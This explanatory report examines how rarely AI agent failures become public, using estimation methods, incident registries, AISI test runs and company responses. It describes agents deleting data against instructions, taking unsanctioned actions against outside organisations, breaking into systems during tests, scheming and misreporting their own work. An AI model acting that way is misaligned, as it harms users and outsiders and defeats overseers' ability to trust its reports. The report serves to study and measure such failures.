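A failure passes through six stages on its way into a database, from detection to falling within the database's scope. If researchers knew what share of failures survives each stage, they could multiply the shares to find out how many reach the end. Nobody has measured them, so the percentages here are invented:

| Stage | Share that passes (invented) | Left from 1,000 failures |
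|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 600 |
| Attribution | 70% | 420 |
| Recording | 80% | 336 |
| Disclosure and reporting | 5% | about 17 |
| Capture | 50% | about 8 |
| Scope | 60% | about 5 |

Each percentage applies only to the failures that passed the previous stage. With these figures, about five failures in 1,000 reach the database, so 100 entries would imply roughly 20,000 failures.

If only the disclosure figure changes, from 5% to 1%, the same 100 entries imply about 100,000 failures. At 20%, they imply about 5,000. Detection matters less, because the total would fall only from 20,000 to 12,000 if people noticed every failure instead of 60% of them. Small errors in the shares also compound. If all six shares were a quarter lower than in the table, the estimate would rise to about 110,000.

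Even a correct average disclosure rate can mislead, because some kinds of failure are more likely to become public than others. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 failures are sudden and have a 20% chance of becoming public, while the other 900 are gradual and have a 0.1% chance. About 21 will become public, and 20 of those will be sudden. Anyone who studied only the public cases would think that nearly all failures are sudden, when only a tenth are. If they also knew that a fifth of sudden failures become public, they might multiply 21 by five and conclude that there were about 105 failures in all.

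Some failures that are not yet public will come out later. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a correction that uses the typical gap between an event and its report to estimate how many recent events have yet to appear. For example, if 30 failures from this year have come out so far, and in earlier years 60% had come out by this point, the eventual total should be about 50. This correction would account for cases like Moffatt's, which took 460 days to come out, but not for failures that never come out.

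### Survey rates against public counts

Surveys can cover incidents that companies never announced, so comparing a survey with a public count should give some idea of how many never became public. In one survey described earlier, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, and in another, 65% reported an agent-related incident. If those rates held for 100,000 businesses that use agents, again an invented figure, between 8,000 and 65,000 of them would have had at least one incident.

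The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, disclosed over nearly five years. Even if all 92 had happened to these businesses in a single year, there would be one public case for every 87 affected businesses at the lower rate and one for every 707 at the higher rate.

These ratios are very rough because the surveys count businesses, the registry counts events, and they define an incident differently. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* reports 188 cases without an attacker between September 2023 and May 2026, about twice the registry's figure over a shorter period. Using that count instead would roughly halve both ratios. Cyera, which sells AI security products, found these cases by reviewing more than 7,200 public reports. It also mentions failures that practitioners and customers discuss informally "behind closed doors", which no count of public reports can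 include.

A better survey would ask companies whether anyone outside had learned of their most recent agent failure. The answers would directly give the disclosure rate for failures the companies had noticed.

#### Starting from usage

Another approach is to estimate failures from how much people use a system. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when people in the United States sought support for them. They combined estimates of user numbers with OpenAI's figures for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (about 0.15%) and for how often different models gave an undesired reply in its tests.

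The estimate was about 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, the team found one individual case in the OECD's monitor for 2024 and three for 2025.

The two sets of figures measure different things, because a poor reply may do no damage, while most of the individual cases in the databases involve someone who was hurt or died. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the databases still missed tens of thousands of failed conversations.

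The same calculation shows why the number of failures is a poor guide to safety. Bad replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the conversations in which they could occur rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from about 60% to a third.

This method depends on a developer publishing usage figures and test results. To estimate lost dental appointments this way, researchers would need to know how many bookings the agents handle and how often they get one wrong. Companies that make booking agents have little reason to publish either figure.

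### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. Researchers can apply this method, called capture–recapture, to lists of incidents.

Suppose database A has 60 cases, database B has 40, and 20 cases appear in both. A has therefore found half of B's cases. If A has also found half of all the cases that exist, there must be 120:

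60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two databases contain 80 different cases between them, so 40 are in neither.

The calculation assumes that a case in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that draw on the same news sources don't meet this condition. Suppose there are really 120 cases, but the databases share 30 instead of 20 because both rely on the same large newspapers. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, which is a third too low.

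Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. Adding a third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, doesn't solve this problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, used all three and notes that they rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reports.

Missed matches raise the estimate, and they can occur because two databases may describe the same failure in different words. If researchers overlooked five of the 20 shared cases, the estimate would rise to 60 × 40 / 15 = 160.

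Wang and colleagues compared the entries with "agent" in the title in two catalogues. One had 16, the other had 20, and six were in both, so the formula gives about 53 incidents, compared with the 30 different ones listed. This estimate is unstable because there are only six matches. Five would give 64 and eight would give 40. The catalogues may also title the same incident differently, with "agent" in only one of the titles. Even a perfect estimate would cover only the incidents these catalogues could have picked up, nearly all of which were already public.

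That last problem is the most serious. If there were 1,000 more failures that no outsider ever heard about, neither database would gain a case, the overlap would stay at 20, and the formula would still give 120.

Researchers who count deaths face the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses records showing which of several reporting systems picked up each fatal incident. Incidents that every system missed are absent from the data and have to be inferred from the pattern of reports about the others. The method also lets researchers group incidents by period or region, because the chance of a report can vary between them. Anyone comparing databases of AI failures could similarly group deleted files separately from wrong answers.

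Capture–recapture would be more useful with a list that did not depend on publicity, such as insurance claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with private data from their customers. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from the database, as would researchers. For now, most of the insured risk from agents falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI, so if an agent deleted a customer's database, the insurer might record it simply as lost data. Small losses that a business pays for itself would not produce a claim.

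### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

For the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, incident databases, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates disclosed up to 5 September 2026 and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. The registry separates them by how they surfaced:

| How the record surfaced | Records | Real harm |
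|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 95% figure overstates how often an agent does harm when it fails without an attacker, because people rarely publicise a failure that they caught or undid. The 1% for responsible disclosures is misleading for the opposite reason. In responsible disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor about a weakness so that the vendor can fix it before anybody exploits it, and if this works, there is no harm to record.

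The overall share, 184 of 487 (38%), depends on how many records of each type the registry contains. If one researcher disclosed another 50 harmless vulnerabilities next month, the share would fall to 34% even though no agent had become safer.

A few publishers have a large influence on the figures. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding records from the ten websites that supplied the most raises this to 40%. The largest supplier is an independent research site.

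The figures on autonomy are easy to misread in the same way. Autonomy may make agents more dangerous, but these figures can't show that it does. Within those 336 records, 54% of the ones about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% of the ones about assistants that mostly respond to a user. But 57 of the 83 records about assistants were responsible disclosures, which almost never involve harm. Kumar and colleagues calculated what the shares in the whole registry would be if every group had the same mix of record types, and got 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants.

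Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products and would benefit from an alarming failure rate, but they don't offer one and warn readers not to calculate one from their data. The company's interest could still have influenced what they looked for, since a security company is well placed to find the vulnerabilities and demonstrations that make up most of the records. Researchers can use the registry to learn how agents can fail, but to estimate how often they fail, they would also need to know how many agents were running and how many tasks those agents completed without trouble.

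### Searching posts on X

Users' own posts can reveal failures that no journalist covered. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with signs of misbehaviour or a shocked reaction. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour, such as an agent deleting files against instructions or lying about its work. They required each post to contain an image or a link to a shared chat, so that there might be a transcript to examine.

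The search covered five months, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

| Step | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model considered possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

On a test set of 52 posts, the stronger model's scores matched the human reviewers' combined scores slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched each other. But 516 of the 698 incidents scored 5, the lowest passing score, which allowed for partial evidence or some doubts about credibility.

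The highest score, 8, went to the agent that published the attack on Scott Shambaugh. It is still doubtful whether that agent acted autonomously, so a high score doesn't establish whether an agent or a person was responsible.

The researchers also merged duplicates imperfectly. They counted five posts about Replit as five separate incidents. Judging by their descriptions, two of these posts appear to be about the deletion of Lemkin's database, which happened in July 2025, before the search period began. Another two describe a single later deletion of a codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of destructive actions by several agents. The effect on a total of 698 is small, but the team manually checked only groups of three or more posts.

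Even so, the search found far more incidents than the usual catalogues contain. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database captured only a small fraction of them. That is good evidence that many failures become public without reaching a database, but much weaker evidence about failures that nobody posted.

Of the 895 posts, 112 were about the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, while most incidents had only one post. If Yue had not worked on AI safety at Meta, her incident might also have had only one.

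Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose by only 70%. Agents may have begun to misbehave more often, but people were also using more agents for more tasks and may have become better at documenting what went wrong. The researchers say they can't separate these explanations because they don't know how many interactions took place.

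#### Who does not post

Confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts, and less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened. Many people who notice a problem never report it. X's users also tend to be technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the search probably overrepresented failures of coding agents and underrepresented failures in healthcare, education and government.

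The dental receptionist fits most of these descriptions. Even one with an X account would be unlikely to photograph the booking screen, describe the error in words that matched the search, and publish a patient's appointment details.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues conclude that the true rate is "almost certainly higher than our data suggests", and that only developers' internal monitoring could show how much higher. The true number of incidents is surely higher than their data suggests, but the study has no rate to compare with the true one.

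### Cases with a denominator

Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of runs or uses in which a failure could have happened. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had that number when it investigated its own tests in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. The Record reports that AISI reviewed all 122 runs, comprising more than 212,000 messages, so the count includes runs without such actions.

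The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI counted 19 separate actions, but most came from a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent. Some agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. If they had been, the usual statistical margin would put the underlying rate between about 4% and 14%, but the real uncertainty is wider.

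None of this gives a rate for ordinary use. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, a combination the public does not get. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

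A dental practice's agent has a much easier task and probably weaker tools, so its rate of attacks on strangers should be far below 8%. Its rate of lost appointments could be higher or lower than 8%, and AISI's tests don't indicate which.

Anthropic's tests show how much the setting matters. Anthropic and AISI both tested AI models on hacking tasks, but Anthropic's first search found three break-ins among roughly 141,000 test runs, a rate nearly 4,000 times lower than AISI's. Part of the difference is that Anthropic was looking for access to real systems, while AISI was looking for any unsanctioned action. Anthropic's search was also less thorough and missed a fourth incident.

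#### Coding sessions in actual use

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a better denominator for everyday work. It covers 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on real projects. The logs came from developers who left their chat histories in public code repositories or agreed to share them. An AI model flagged moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second check removed almost half of them. That left 16,118 episodes, nearly eight for every ten sessions, although one session could contain several.

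In 38% of the episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 23% it misreported its own work, such as by claiming success too early. Tang and colleagues judged that 90.5% of the episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. That percentage is approximate, because the AI model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample.

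Very few of these episodes can have become known as agent failures. If 1% had entered the Agent Incident Registry, they would account for 161 records, but the registry has only 92 failures without an attacker. Most of the episodes were too minor to belong there, such as an agent adding an unwanted button to a web page.

The count leaves out failures that the developer did not object to in the chat. Some developers would have fixed the code themselves without comment, and others would not have noticed the error. The sample also excludes companies that keep their code and chat histories private, and their failures are the hardest to see.

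### Many serious failures, or mostly small ones?

These methods leave room for two quite different views of the failures that stay hidden.

On one view, hidden failures are numerous and differ in kind from the known ones. Sudden losses attract publicity, so the public record is full of deleted databases, while failures that resemble correct work go unreported. An agent might apply the wrong discount for a year, reject good job applicants or tell customers that they have no right to a refund. The people affected would blame the company's policy or their own bad luck. On this view, most of the damage agents do could be of kinds that barely appear in the known cases, and fixing the publicised problems would leave most of it in place. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* makes a similar point about children, whose growing dependence on a chatbot or exposure to subtle persuasion rarely produces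 a single event to report.

On the other view, most hidden failures are small and quickly repaired, while serious ones reach outsiders and become public. When PocketOS lost its database, people were soon standing at rental counters without a booking. More harm usually means more witnesses, which quickly raises the chance that somebody speaks. Suppose that each person who notices a failure has a 2% chance of making it public, independently of the others. The chance that it comes out is then 2% with one witness and 87% with 100. Serious losses also give people reasons to sue, claim on insurance or demand an explanation. If this view is right, the public record omits many minor failures but few serious ones.

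The two views make different predictions:

| Question | If hidden failures are numerous and different | If they are mostly small and repaired | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What turns up when someone searches complete records? | Serious failures that nobody had reported | Many minor errors and few serious surprises | Mostly minor errors in coding sessions; four break-ins in Anthropic's tests |
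| Do the people affected notice serious failures? | Often not | Nearly always | PocketOS's customers did; two organisations that Claude broke into did not |
| What kinds of failure stay hidden? | More false reports and wrong figures than in public cases | Milder versions of the public cases | Agents misreported their work in 23% of the coding episodes |
| What do users' own posts add? | Serious failures that the press missed | Mostly losses that people could recover from | Mostly limited harm, with some serious exceptions |

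Searching beyond the news turns up many more failures, whatever the method, so there is good evidence that they are numerous. There is also good evidence that most are small, at least for coding agents. Tang and colleagues found mainly wasted effort. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was limited or recoverable, even though people are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a trivial one. Exceptions included an agent that destroyed a system holding two and a half years of student submissions and another that sent a stranger about $270,000 in cryptocurrency.

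There is less evidence that people quickly repair the small failures. Only 9% of the episodes in the coding sessions had a visible resolution, and in nine out of ten of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. In many of the others, the developer may have repaired the failure outside the chat or given up.

The weakest claim is that serious failures become public. Anthropic didn't find its January 2026 break-in until August, and two of the organisations in the other incidents had noticed nothing, even though outsiders were affected. One could reply that these were hacking tests, in which going unnoticed is part of the skill, and that an organisation would notice a loss large enough to hurt it. That reply is persuasive for a deleted database, but less so for a wrong figure in a budget, which can cost a great deal without anyone noticing the loss.

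A company's silence doesn't show which of the two views is right. When an incident was missing from a company's securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues could not tell whether it had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. If an agent overcharges 10,000 customers by $5 each, every error is small, but the total is $50,000. The calculation with 100 witnesses doesn't apply here, because most customers would never notice $5, so they couldn't report it. It also fails when all the witnesses work for the same company and have signed the same confidentiality clause.

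A random sample of completed tasks from ordinary businesses would help researchers estimate how many failures never became public. The sample would have to be large, because if one task in 10,000 goes seriously wrong, researchers would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure. They would also need to check the results against bank statements, booking systems and what customers say happened, because an agent may report success after making a mistake.

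## What companies changed afterwards, and whether publicity was the reason

Publicity sometimes leads a company to fix its agent, but a fix announced within days of a failure becoming public, as many are, doesn't prove that it did. The company may already have been working on the fix, or may have acted because a customer complained. Some promised changes also arrive late.

### Replit's separate databases

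Fortune reported that after Lemkin's posts, Masad promised to separate test databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a planning mode in which the agent could not change anything. Replit also let the agent consult the company's documentation. Lemkin had wanted a code freeze that the agent could not ignore, but Replit did not offer one.

| Change | Earliest known sign | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
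| Separate test and live databases | Probably May 2025, before the deletion | In beta for new apps from 21 July 2025; last shared databases closed on 8 June 2026 |
| Access to documentation for the agent | After the deletion | By 1 August 2025 |
| Planning-only mode | Masad's reply to Lemkin | 5 September 2025 |
| A code freeze the agent cannot ignore | Lemkin's complaint | Not among these changes |

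Replit was working on separating development and production databases before Lemkin lost his data. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the maker of an online basketball game asked how to add features without damaging games in progress. Someone replied that a Replit employee was testing a "dev/prod DB split" and linked to a post on X. The number in that link encodes the time of posting, about 2 July 2025, two weeks before the deletion.

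The plan was probably even older. Plushcap summarises an undated Replit post that announced the separation, security scanning and a way to view earlier versions of an app. Replit (2025) released similar features on 16 May, so the post probably dates from around then.

Publicity may still have brought the launch forward. Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025) dates Replit's announcement of the beta to 21 July, the day after Masad answered Lemkin. The system would have taken more than a day to build, but if it was nearly ready, Replit could have decided within a day to release it early. Replit's internal schedule from early July would show whether the launch had been planned for later.

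heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the separation should reach all users within a few weeks. Some had to wait much longer. When customers copied an app under the old system, the copy could go on using the original's test database, even after they published it. Replit's *Fix a published app using a shared database* told them to move their data before those databases closed in June 2026, more than ten months after the beta began.

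The change to the agent's access to documentation is more clearly linked to Lemkin's case, because the agent had wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Replit named Lemkin in a 29 July post that described improvements to how the agent used documentation. On 1 August, it announced that the agent had direct access to all the documentation (Replit, 2025).

Masad presented the planning mode as an answer to the "code freeze" complaint, and Replit released it seven weeks after the deletion (Replit, 2025). But Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, notes that Anthropic had added a plan mode to Claude Code in June. Replit might well have copied the feature to keep up with competitors.

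A planning mode helps only while the customer stays in it. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* welcomed the changes but doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze. Separating development from production gives stronger protection. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can now read a copy of the live data but cannot modify the live database. Changes to the database's structure take effect when the customer publishes the app, and Replit asks for approval first. That restriction would have protected the contacts even if the agent ignored Lemkin's instructions.

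### Cursor's labels

Cursor's labelling of AI replies has the strongest link to publicity. Truell announced it in the Hacker News discussion about Sam's false answer. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes him saying that AI responses in email support "are now clearly labeled as such". He added that the company had refunded the customer who raised the problem. There is no sign that Anysphere had planned the labels before customers discovered that Sam was a bot.

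The company also fixed the logouts, which apparently came from a timing fault on slow connections. It would probably have fixed them without the scandal over Sam, because customers were reporting them on its forum and someone there had already promised a fix.

The labels seem to have lasted. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, apparently from July 2025, customers refer to Sam as an AI bot. In *How to get a human reply*, apparently from about August 2026, a customer quotes the name "Cursor's AI Support Assistant". The customers in these threads knew they were writing to an AI, but the threads can't show that every automated reply carries a label.

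Many customers wanted to deal with a person instead of the bot. In the 2025 thread, two customers say that the bot said it would connect them with someone, but they then heard nothing. In the later thread, a customer had sent three support requests in about ten days, and the AI assistant had answered and closed them all, even after the customer directly asked for a human.

The labels did not make the answers accurate either. In the thread *How to get in touch with a human being at cursor?*, a customer complained that Sam had wrongly said an AI model was free to use. The thread is undated, so Sam may have made the mistake before the labels were added.

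### OpenAI, Amazon and New York

OpenAI widened its monitoring of its own agents after July 2026, but publicity was only one of the pressures on it. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, that company had gone to the police, and OpenAI's investigation had found warnings that its staff had not acted on properly. The break-in might have forced the change even if it had stayed private.

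The warnings had not been enough to prevent the break-in. This suggests that companies don't always correct a fault as soon as they know about it, although the staff may not have understood how serious this one was.

Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI monitors its agents without the kind of access it has given METR. In September, OpenAI published the procedure it had promised for telling the public about misbehaving models, a change that is easier to check. Publicity very probably prompted this change, because outside researchers had just exposed the lack of a procedure.

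Publicity may not have been why Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production systems. On the day the *Financial Times* reported the Kiro outage, two months after it happened, Amazon said the requirement was already in place. The article therefore can't have caused the change, though the reporters' questions might have. Amazon also said that no customer had complained, so its engineers may simply have examined the outage and added the requirement.

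Publicity can have little effect. New York City's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after The Markup's report, until a new mayor was looking for savings.

### Did Air Canada correct its chatbot?

Air Canada told Moffatt a year before the ruling that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. This at first seems a good example of a company correcting a problem without publicity.

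It is not known whether Air Canada made the update. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision mentions the airline's email but no correction. According to an Ars Technica report excerpted on downes.ca, a reporter visited Air Canada's website on a Friday shortly after the ruling and found no chatbot support. Air Canada did not answer when Ars Technica asked whether it still used the chatbot.

The chatbot's absence has several possible explanations. Air Canada may have corrected the chatbot's error in 2023 and removed the chatbot later for another reason. It may instead have left the error in place for a year and removed the chatbot when the press covered the case. The chatbot may also have been unavailable only on the day its absence was noticed. A customer's screenshot from mid-2023, or the airline's record of changes to the chatbot, would help show which explanation is right.

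Moffatt's private complaint did at least get the airline to admit the fault. The airline probably then fixed the text, since doing so would have been cheap and would have prevented more claims like Moffatt's. But even if it corrected the fault for future customers, it still refused Moffatt's refund.

### Whether private complaints are enough

People who think publicity drives correction can point to how companies treat private complaints. In *Question to the Community*, a Cursor customer reported that support had ignored more than 20 emails over several weeks, and that replies became slightly more frequent only after the customer complained on the forum. This is one customer's impression, but companies do have more reason to respond to public complaints, because ignoring an email risks losing one subscription, while a popular post can put off thousands of potential customers. If publicity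 does drive correction, agents whose failures stay private will improve more slowly.

The opposing view is that business customers can get companies to change without a public scandal, because they see the failures themselves and bear the losses. They can complain, refuse to renew, or insist on better terms. Replit offers some evidence for this. Customers were setting up separate databases by hand as early as January 2025, and the game maker described "walking on eggshells" with every update. Replit was already building what these customers wanted before Lemkin drew public attention to its absence.

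However, customers can also ask a supplier for less protection. After Replit separated the test and live databases, one customer started the thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, called the new arrangement "a little annoying" and asked how to go back. Other users suggested connecting the live app to the test database, which would undo much of the protection.

#### Customers who leave

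There is little evidence that customers punish suppliers by leaving. Goldman reported cancellations at Cursor in April 2025, when its maker, Anysphere, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of nearly $10 billion. By December, the company was worth $29 billion and its AI help desk was handling 80% of its employees' support tickets, according to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025). Some customers left, and Anysphere might have grown faster without the mistake, but any loss was small compared with demand for its product.

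Neither Lemkin nor Crane gave up on AI after losing data. A customer's threat to leave may have more effect in a slower market, where a supplier can't replace lost customers so easily.

Changing supplier may also change less than a customer expects. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. A dental practice that replaces its booking agent could get another built on the same model. It might still be better off if the new product had tighter permissions, since permissions often determine how much damage a mistake can do.

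#### Contracts, notices and insurance

Large customers can negotiate for tests, compensation or prompt warnings about faults, but small ones, such as dental practices, usually have to accept standard terms. These contracts are normally confidential, so it is hard to find out how often customers obtain these concessions.

The same is true of private incident notices. A developer might email all its customers about a fault and correct it within a day without the public ever knowing. In 2026, Anthropic privately notified the organisations its models had broken into and the agencies whose websites they had misused. These notices are known because Anthropic or the recipients later spoke publicly. They went to affected outsiders, so they reveal little about what developers tell paying customers about ordinary mistakes.

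Insurers could reward businesses for using safer agents, but they have not yet priced most of the risk from agents, so a careless business may pay no more than a careful one. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, but satisfied underwriters have little reason to demand improvements.

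Some insurers have started to exclude losses caused by AI. A business with such an exclusion has a reason to choose its AI agent carefully, because the business must pay for the agent's mistakes itself. But a blanket exclusion offers no discount for choosing well, and a small firm may not notice the clause until it makes a claim.

Trout and colleagues cite another survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because of concerns about errors and malfunctions. This puts pressure on suppliers, and most of that pressure involves no public scandal at the customer's own company. But the concerns may come partly from reading about scandals at other companies, which makes the two views harder to separate.

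Private pressure probably gets suppliers to fix many faults that customers notice quickly and that are easy to correct. Publicity matters more when the supplier would rather not act, as with disclosing that Sam was a bot, or when many other customers need the same correction. Neither helps much with a wrong figure that nobody has noticed.

### Did lessons pass from one company to another?

Agents kept deleting data after July 2025. Days after Lemkin's posts, the software blogger Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted a user's files. That was too soon for anyone to have learned much. But by the time agents deleted data at PocketOS in April 2026 and the 48,000 files that September, other developers had had plenty of time to study Replit's response.

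Replit's remedy of separation would not have prevented either deletion, because some separation was already in place in both cases. PocketOS had a separate test environment, but its agent found a credential that worked outside it. The developer who lost the files had two copies of the project, but the agent's script followed links from one into the other.

Replit could also make its fix alone, because it supplied both the agent and the database. In the PocketOS case, Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model and Railway the storage, while PocketOS itself kept the credential. Any of them could have added a safeguard, and each could reasonably have expected another to do so. Railway had already built a suitable one, a delay before deletions became final, but had not applied it to deletions made by programs.

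The repeated cases show that publicity had not removed the danger, and that a lesson as specific as "separate your databases" does not carry over to every system. Whether agents became less safe is unclear, because there is no figure for how widely they were used.

OpenAI's statement of July 2026 prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, which is the best example of one company learning from another. Anthropic could do this easily because it ran similar tests and had old records to search. A small business that reads about PocketOS may lack the information it needs to check its own systems, such as a list of the credentials its agent can reach.

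Lessons can also spread without publicity if someone collects them. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and used it to develop advice on safer practice. They credit that advice with contributing to a sharp fall in deaths. For AI, they propose that the US standards agency, NIST, run a voluntary database of anonymous reports, like the one NASA runs for aviation. The firm that maintains a booking agent for a thousand dental practices could then report that the agent was losing appointments, without naming itself or its clients, and the makers of other booking agents could check theirs for the same fault.
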